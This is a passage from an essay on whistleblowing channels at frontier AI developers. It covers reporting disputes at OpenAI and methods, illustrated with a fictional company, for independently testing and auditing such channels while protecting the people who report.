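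None of these accounts mentions the Integrity Line. The researchers had raised their concerns under their own names, so the case is not evidence that the anonymous line leaks or that OpenAI ignores what comes through it. The case does show a gap in OpenAI's policy, which protects people who report to a government body. METR isn't one, and the policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Employees who work with outside evaluators every day therefore need to know exactly, preferably in writing, what they may share.

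The dismissals could also discourage reporting, whichever side is right. OpenAI's remaining employees know that three colleagues who criticized the company lost their jobs, and they can't see the evidence that OpenAI says justified the dismissals. At Millstone, outsiders investigated similar disputes and the company reversed one of its decisions. OpenAI has not announced an outside investigation or a reversal.

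### Resignations and open letters

Some people at AI companies have spoken publicly instead. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face incident contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings about where AI is heading drew lawmakers' attention. The resignation does not show that Anthropic's channel failed, because the incident happened at OpenAI and the warnings were about the whole technology. An anonymous report to the Responsible Scaling Officer could hardly have changed the industry's direction. It would be useful for companies to ask people who resign over safety whether they tried an internal channel first and what came of it.

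More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Many of them are clearly willing to criticize their industry in public, but it is easier to join a thousand colleagues in criticism about a general question than to accuse one's own manager of leaving a false result in a safety report, which Ruth would have to do alone.

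## How an outside reviewer could test an AI developer's channel

Outsiders have judged AI developers' reporting channels mostly by reading company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave four of eight companies the highest mark, 10 points, for anonymous two-way reporting, and gave three zero. A company could earn those points with a web form that nobody answers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and warn that written commitments may not match practice.

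A reviewer with access to a developer's staff and files could use all five kinds of check. Each helps answer some of the four questions about a channel, but each misses different problems.

| Check | Can people find and use it? | Does it protect identity? | Does someone able and independent fix the problem? | Do reporters go unpunished and hear back? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Finds dead links and forms that require a company login | Finds demands for a name and attempts to trace the sender | Measures the speed and quality of the first response | Confirms that a reply arrives | Retaliation, most repairs, and people who never try the channel |
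| Case tracing | Reveals which routes and departments produce reports | Counts the people who opened each file | Establishes who investigated and whether the correction happened | Finds missing replies and, for named senders, later changes in pay or duties | Concerns that nobody filed |
| Surveys and interviews | Measure how many people know the channel | Measure whether staff believe the promise of anonymity | Measure whether staff expect a report to change anything | Find retaliation that never reached a file | People too frightened to answer, and whether the beliefs are correct |
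| Outcome statistics | Point to groups that never report | Count anonymous senders whom someone later identified | Give the time to close and the share substantiated | Count complaints of retaliation | Why a number is high or low |
| Comparison with outside complaints | Finds staff who went elsewhere first | Sometimes reveals why they avoided the channel | Finds concerns that the company dismissed and a regulator confirmed | Finds retaliation claims made elsewhere | People who told nobody |

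Surveys and case tracing are the best pair of methods because each covers much of what the other misses. Test reports take little effort, and the reviewer knows exactly what the company received.

### Existing proposals for outside review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent party check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They would turn each commitment into "controls", specific steps that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. For Anthropic's promise of quarterly board updates, a reviewer could check that the board received four updates in a year and that together they listed every report in the log.

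Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of such a review, which differ in depth. In the minimal version, the reviewer uses sources such as organization charts, board minutes and interviews with senior executives, and so could miss everything that frightened employees know. The middle version adds interviews with ordinary staff. Only the most thorough version includes walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a process from start to finish, much as in case tracing.

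*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of a developer's safety and security as a whole, at four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one AI system and take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second level, they spend months, interview staff in several departments and can detect gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

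That proposal includes protected whistleblowing channels as one way for auditors to learn that a company is withholding information. Because the audit would rely partly on the channel, auditors would need to test it before treating a lack of reports as reassuring.

Transparency International's *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025) lists 74 indicators for assessing the channel itself, covering reports, retaliation, staff trust and resources. One is the number of anonymous senders whose identities became known, broken down by whether the sender chose to come forward, a handler broke confidentiality or the circumstances revealed who they were. Few companies could produce that figure today. The organization also offers a self-assessment with more than 130 questions, according to PubKGroup. Companies normally use both tools to assess themselves, though Nowers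 and Terracol suggest that regulators and staff representatives could use the indicators too.

### Appointing the reviewer

As an illustration, take an invented AI developer called Larkfield, with 3,000 staff. About 300 of them work on safety and security, in 30 teams of ten. Larkfield's channel received 48 reports last year, or 1.6 per 100 people, almost exactly the median in NAVEX's benchmark. That figure can't tell the board whether the channel works. (All of Larkfield's figures are made up.)

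SB 53 does not require an outside review, so Larkfield would have to commission one voluntarily. Its chief executive should not choose the reviewer, because some reports may be about the chief executive. It would be better to leave the choice to a committee of directors who don't work for the company. A regulator's approval of the reviewer would add credibility, as it did when the NRC vetted Little Harbor for Millstone, but a developer may not find an agency willing to give it.

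No single type of firm has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms high on compliance work and low on knowledge of advanced AI. They rate AI evaluation firms such as METR high on AI knowledge and low on compliance work, and suggest combining the two. A review of a reporting channel also needs somebody who understands retaliation and employment law.

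Homewood and colleagues warn against reviewers who sell the company other services, including model evaluations, but the firms that know the most about AI are the ones that do such evaluations. A firm that wants access to Larkfield's next model has a reason to review the company leniently. Larkfield could avoid this by hiring individual technical experts who have no other business with it. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. For the two highest levels of assurance, they want stricter rules, including payment from a source other than the company.

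The contract should let employees tell the reviewer anything about the channel, including confidential details of the problems they reported, and every employee should get that permission in writing. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, which partly concerned their contact with outside safety groups, gives employees good reason to ask for it. OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors in October, and those could also cover its Integrity Line.

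### Sending the test reports

The chair of Larkfield's committee authorizes the tests in writing. Only the reviewer, the chair, one other director and one engineer know the texts and dates. They do not tell the chief executive, the compliance staff, the security department or the hotline vendor's operators. The tests can then show whether security staff try to trace a sender, which policy documents would not reveal.

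The engineer creates a harmless record for each test report to refer to, such as a log entry showing that someone tested the wrong version of a model that nobody uses. This lets the reviewer see whether the investigator can find and understand the evidence, which Soltes could not do with his hypothetical questions. To avoid casting suspicion on real people, each report follows three rules:

- It names nobody and mentions no job that only a few people hold.
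- It describes something that at least 100 people could have seen, so that no manager can guess at a sender.
- It concerns a process or a record and does not accuse anyone of lying.

The two directors can read the case files, and they end a test before anyone interviews an employee, locks an account or delays a release. Larkfield tells its compliance staff once a year that tests happen, but not when, and requires them to treat every report as real so that they don't dismiss a strange but genuine report as a test. Afterwards, the reviewer removes the tests from the company's statistics.

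The reviewer must also decide in advance what counts as success. At Larkfield, a test succeeds if the sender gets an acknowledgment within two business days and a relevant question or answer within ten, and the case reaches someone who can understand it.

Suppose all the tests succeed. The channel may still fail some of the time. If it fails on a share f of reports, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

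f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Larkfield's 20 tests all succeed, so the reviewer can rule out a failure rate much above 14% with reasonable confidence. If the true rate were above 14%, all 20 tests would succeed less than one time in 20. But a 14% failure rate would still mean that the channel failed for nearly seven of Larkfield's 48 real reports. If 60 tests had all succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 5%. If one of the 20 tests had failed, it would have been about 22%.

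Sixty tests would be better, but they would outnumber the real reports, and the staff would probably notice. Larkfield therefore spreads 20 tests over a year. It could combine three years of results if it kept the same vendor, staff and procedures.

The formula also assumes the tests are independent. Twenty messages sent through the same form in the same week, all handled by the same careful person, are closer to one test than to 20. The reviewer should vary the route, the subject and the time, and send some messages on a holiday and some in the week before a major release. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of report tested.

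### Estimating how much goes unreported

A perfect score on the tests would not help if people who saw problems kept quiet. If k people know of a problem and each reports it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all stay silent is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| People who know (k) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
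| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 99% |

The top row matters most at AI developers, where perhaps only two people understand a particular safety test. When many people do the same job, somebody will probably speak up even if each of them is fairly timid. A small expert team can't rely on numbers in this way, and its members are also easier to identify.

The formula usually overestimates the chance of a report, because people on the same team are often afraid for the same reasons. Five colleagues may have the same manager, hold shares in the same company and remember the same person who lost a promotion after complaining. Suppose that in half of all teams each person would report with probability 0.8, and in the other half nobody would dare. The average probability is still 0.4, but the chance that at least one of five people reports falls from 92% to 50%.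 Having more people know about the problem barely raises that chance, because nobody in the frightened teams would report it. People may also keep quiet because they assume that a colleague will report it.

The reviewer can estimate p with a survey that asks whether people saw a serious safety problem in the past year and, if so, whether they told anyone with the power to act. The estimate is the number who told someone divided by the number who saw a problem. Nowers and Terracol suggest asking whether people *would* report wrongdoing internally, which is a good measure of trust but a poor estimate of p. Mondaq's *Increased Anonymous Reporting Is A Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* describes recent findings that many employees who said they were inclined to report misconduct did not do so when they saw it. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 72% of employees who observed misconduct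 reported it. That figure is only a rough comparison because it covers many ordinary kinds of misconduct that are easier to recognize than a flawed model evaluation.

At Larkfield, 1,800 of the 3,000 staff answered. Of these, 150 saw a serious safety problem and 60 of them reported it, so p is 0.4. But in the safety and security group, only eight of the 40 people who saw a problem reported it, so p is 0.2. If five of those specialists knew of a problem, the chance that at least one would report it is 67%, and shared fear would lower that chance. With only 40 people, the true p could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.35, which puts the chance between 41% and 88%. The 1,200 people who did not answer may also be more afraid than those who did.

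### Surveying small teams

Employees will not answer honestly if their manager can work out who said what. The reviewer should therefore run the survey on its own system, withhold individual answers from Larkfield, and merge any group with fewer than ten responses into another. It should also paraphrase written comments, because colleagues may recognize the writer's style.

Randomized response, a technique from the 1960s, offers stronger protection. In one version, each person privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Did you keep quiet about a serious problem?" Anyone who gets heads says yes regardless of the truth, and everyone else answers honestly, so a yes doesn't prove that the person kept quiet. Since about half of the answers are automatic, the reviewer can estimate the share of people who kept quiet by subtracting 50% from the share of yes answers and doubling the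 result. If 60% say yes, the estimate is 20%.

The coin makes the estimate much less precise. With 600 answers, the margin of error around that 20% is about 8 percentage points. With 20 answers it is about 43 points, which makes the result useless. The technique can therefore protect people in small teams only if the reviewer pools answers from many teams.

Interviews can expose people too. If one engineer spends two hours with the reviewer and everyone else spends 20 minutes, the manager will notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors checking compliance with treaties give all employees visits of equal length. It acknowledges that this would be impractical at very large companies, where inspectors could see only the most relevant staff. Larkfield's reviewer picks two people by lottery from each of the 30 safety and security teams and talks to each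 person for 45 minutes. Anyone else can book an interview outside the office.

### Tracing cases without exposing the reporters

The reviewer chooses which cases to trace, using the hotline vendor's log as well as Larkfield's own list. A case that appears only in the vendor's log has gone missing. Of the 48 reports, the reviewer reads all 12 that concern model safety and 18 chosen at random from the rest. The reviewer works on Larkfield's premises, from copies without names where possible, and sends any questions for anonymous reporters through the two-way system.

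A reviewer can also use the access log, which Nowers and Terracol recommend keeping, to check for risks to anonymity. In one case, 19 people opened a report that only four needed to read. Nobody leaked the sender's name, but the other 15 had an unnecessary chance to guess it.

A reviewer can expose a reporter by questioning a team soon after one of its members sends a report, because the manager may suspect that a report exists without having seen it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, analyze this problem for an auditor that chooses which organizations to inspect, and note that the targets could also be teams within one company. They propose selecting targets partly at random, so that a visit might have nothing to do with a report.

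A number called δ (delta) measures the remaining risk. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that an employee did or did not send a particular report. If δ is 0.1, watching every visit the auditor makes can raise the manager's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%. The protection weakens if the same person sends several reports.

This protection makes the visits less well targeted. Richter and Kusner prove that visiting the most-reported team on some occasions and a random team on others can never do much better than choosing at random every time. With ten teams and a δ of 0.1, the auditor would pick the most-reported team at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They propose adding random noise to each team's running count of reports and visiting the team with the highest result. This worked much better in their simulations, but it requires one team to have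 clearly more reports than the rest. Most of Larkfield's teams have none or one, so the noise would hide the difference. There are only 30 safety and security teams, so the reviewer can visit them all.

### Deciding whether a report was right

A compliance officer usually asks whether someone broke a rule, but in AI there may be no clear rule to break. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol might not violate any existing law. SB 53 has since made it illegal for large developers to ignore their published frameworks, but the frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 18% on their 65 criteria. They found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

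The reviewer should therefore record separately whether the facts in a report were correct and whether what happened broke a rule. Larkfield closed four of the 12 safety cases as "no violation". The reviewer finds that in three of these, the facts were correct but the framework was too loosely worded to forbid what happened. Counting those reports as unsubstantiated would make the senders look mistaken and leave the weak wording in place.

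A reviewer can also compare a developer's practices with Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, under the code developers should periodically tell staff about their whistleblower policy and let them challenge decisions about the most serious risks. The reviewer can check both by asking staff when they last heard about the policy and what happened when somebody objected to such a decision.

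The reviewer should also measure speed differently at an AI developer. For each safety report, the reviewer should record whether someone with the authority to delay the release made a decision before it happened. Larkfield takes a median of 24 days to close a case, slightly better than NAVEX's median of 28, but Ruth, the engineer who found a false test result, had only three weeks before the release. Larkfield confirmed five of its 12 safety reports and corrected two of the problems only after the models were on sale. The reviewer should check each correction directly, for example by looking at the rerun of a test, instead of relying on a note marked "resolved".

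### Complaints made elsewhere and people who left

Thompson's comparison of concerns raised internally and externally at nuclear plants is harder to make for one AI developer because the numbers are small. Larkfield knows of two outside complaints, which are too few to show a trend, but the reviewer can ask whether the senders tried the internal channel first. Nowers and Terracol recommend recording this for retaliation complaints. Someone who tried the channel first was probably dissatisfied with the result, while someone who skipped it may not have known about it or trusted it.

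Larkfield will not know about every outside complaint. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal and urged people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use it, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The reviewer could ask the office for the number of complaints, either as a total or a range, though it may refuse. A rise in complaints soon after the portal opened could also be due to the publicity.

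People who have left can speak more freely, but many still have money at stake. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, as The Information reported. OpenAI has removed that policy, but former staff of any private company may still need its cooperation to sell their shares. Larkfield therefore promises in writing that nothing anyone tells the reviewer will affect their equity, and the reviewer checks that Larkfield's standard departure agreements don't contradict the promise.

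The reviewer interviews all 25 people who left the safety and security teams in the past year and 35 others. The company's HR department should not conduct the interviews, since a departing employee may want a reference. The interviews take place at least three months after departure and include the question "Did you know of a serious problem that you did not report?" For people who stayed and reported under their own names, the reviewer compares later equity grants and performance reviews with those of similar colleagues. A developer can punish someone severely by granting them fewer shares, without changing their salary or title.

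### The company's objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. Those audits cover safety and security generally, so a review of the channel alone should cost less. Even $600,000 is only 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 requires to have a channel. The Larkfield survey and team interviews would take about 350 hours of staff time if each survey took ten minutes. The objection is stronger for small developers because some costs are not lower for smaller companies. They could start with a few test reports and a short survey run by an outsider.

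Leaks are a more serious concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A file about a safety report may describe a dangerous ability or a way around a safeguard. But the reviewer rarely needs model weights or training code, and can read the sensitive files in a monitored room without taking copies. Perhaps only one technical expert needs to see the most dangerous details. Developers already allow riskier access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses.

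Trade secrets are also an easy excuse for refusing access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds information without adequate justification. The reviewer could state how many case files Larkfield withheld and mark as failed any question that could not be answered without them.

Managers may worry that more publicity will bring false or malicious reports. Some reports will certainly be wrong, and an accusation can hurt an innocent person even if it is not upheld. The remedy is a fair investigation. Nowers and Terracol count appeals by the accused as well as by whistleblowers, and the reviewer should read both sides of a case. A report the company could not substantiate is not necessarily false, as Larkfield's three "no violation" cases show.

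Lawyers may object that a written review could later be used to prove that the company knew about a danger. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that evidence that a company knew of harms and did not respond appropriately may help establish negligence. Hiring a law firm could keep the findings confidential under attorney-client privilege, but outsiders would learn little and employees might suspect a cover-up. A better answer is to agree on deadlines for corrections before the review starts, so that the record also contains the company's response.

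The review could also be wrong. Frightened people may tell the reviewer nothing, and a friendly reviewer may not press them. Homewood and colleagues warn that an undeserved pass would create a false sense of security. That risk is a good reason to publish the review's limits along with its results.

### What to publish

AIWI distinguishes between publishing a policy, which it considers the minimum, and regularly publishing evidence of how well the system works. Larkfield could publish such evidence without exposing anyone if it left out small numbers and recognizable stories. Nowers and Terracol suggest ranges such as "zero", "1–3" and "four and above".

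| Part of the review | Public summary | Full report to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | 20 sent, all answered on time; the true failure rate could be as high as 14% | The texts and dates, and any weakness in the replies |
| Survey | 60% response rate; 40% of those who saw a serious problem reported it, and about 20% in safety and security | Results for every group large enough to protect its members |
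| Case tracing | 48 reports; 1–3 confirmed safety problems corrected only after release | What went wrong in each case, without the sender's name |
| Outside complaints | 1–3 known to the company | Whether the senders had tried the internal channel |
| The reviewer | Name, fee, other business with Larkfield and any files withheld | The same, with the reasons for withholding files |

Ranges do not help if readers can recover the exact number by subtraction. If Larkfield published a total report count of 48, and its published counts for all but one department added up to 47, readers could tell that the remaining department had sent one report. The reviewer should also compare each year's summary with the previous one before publication, because a small change can reveal a new case.

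The reviewer should write the public summary, and Larkfield should be able to correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. A regulator could receive the full report if the company agreed or the law required it. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months in their more thorough versions, and Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Events such as a change of hotline vendor, a large layoff or the dismissal of a well-known internal critic should prompt an earlier check. After such a dismissal, an earlier survey would be weak evidence of whether people still dared to report.
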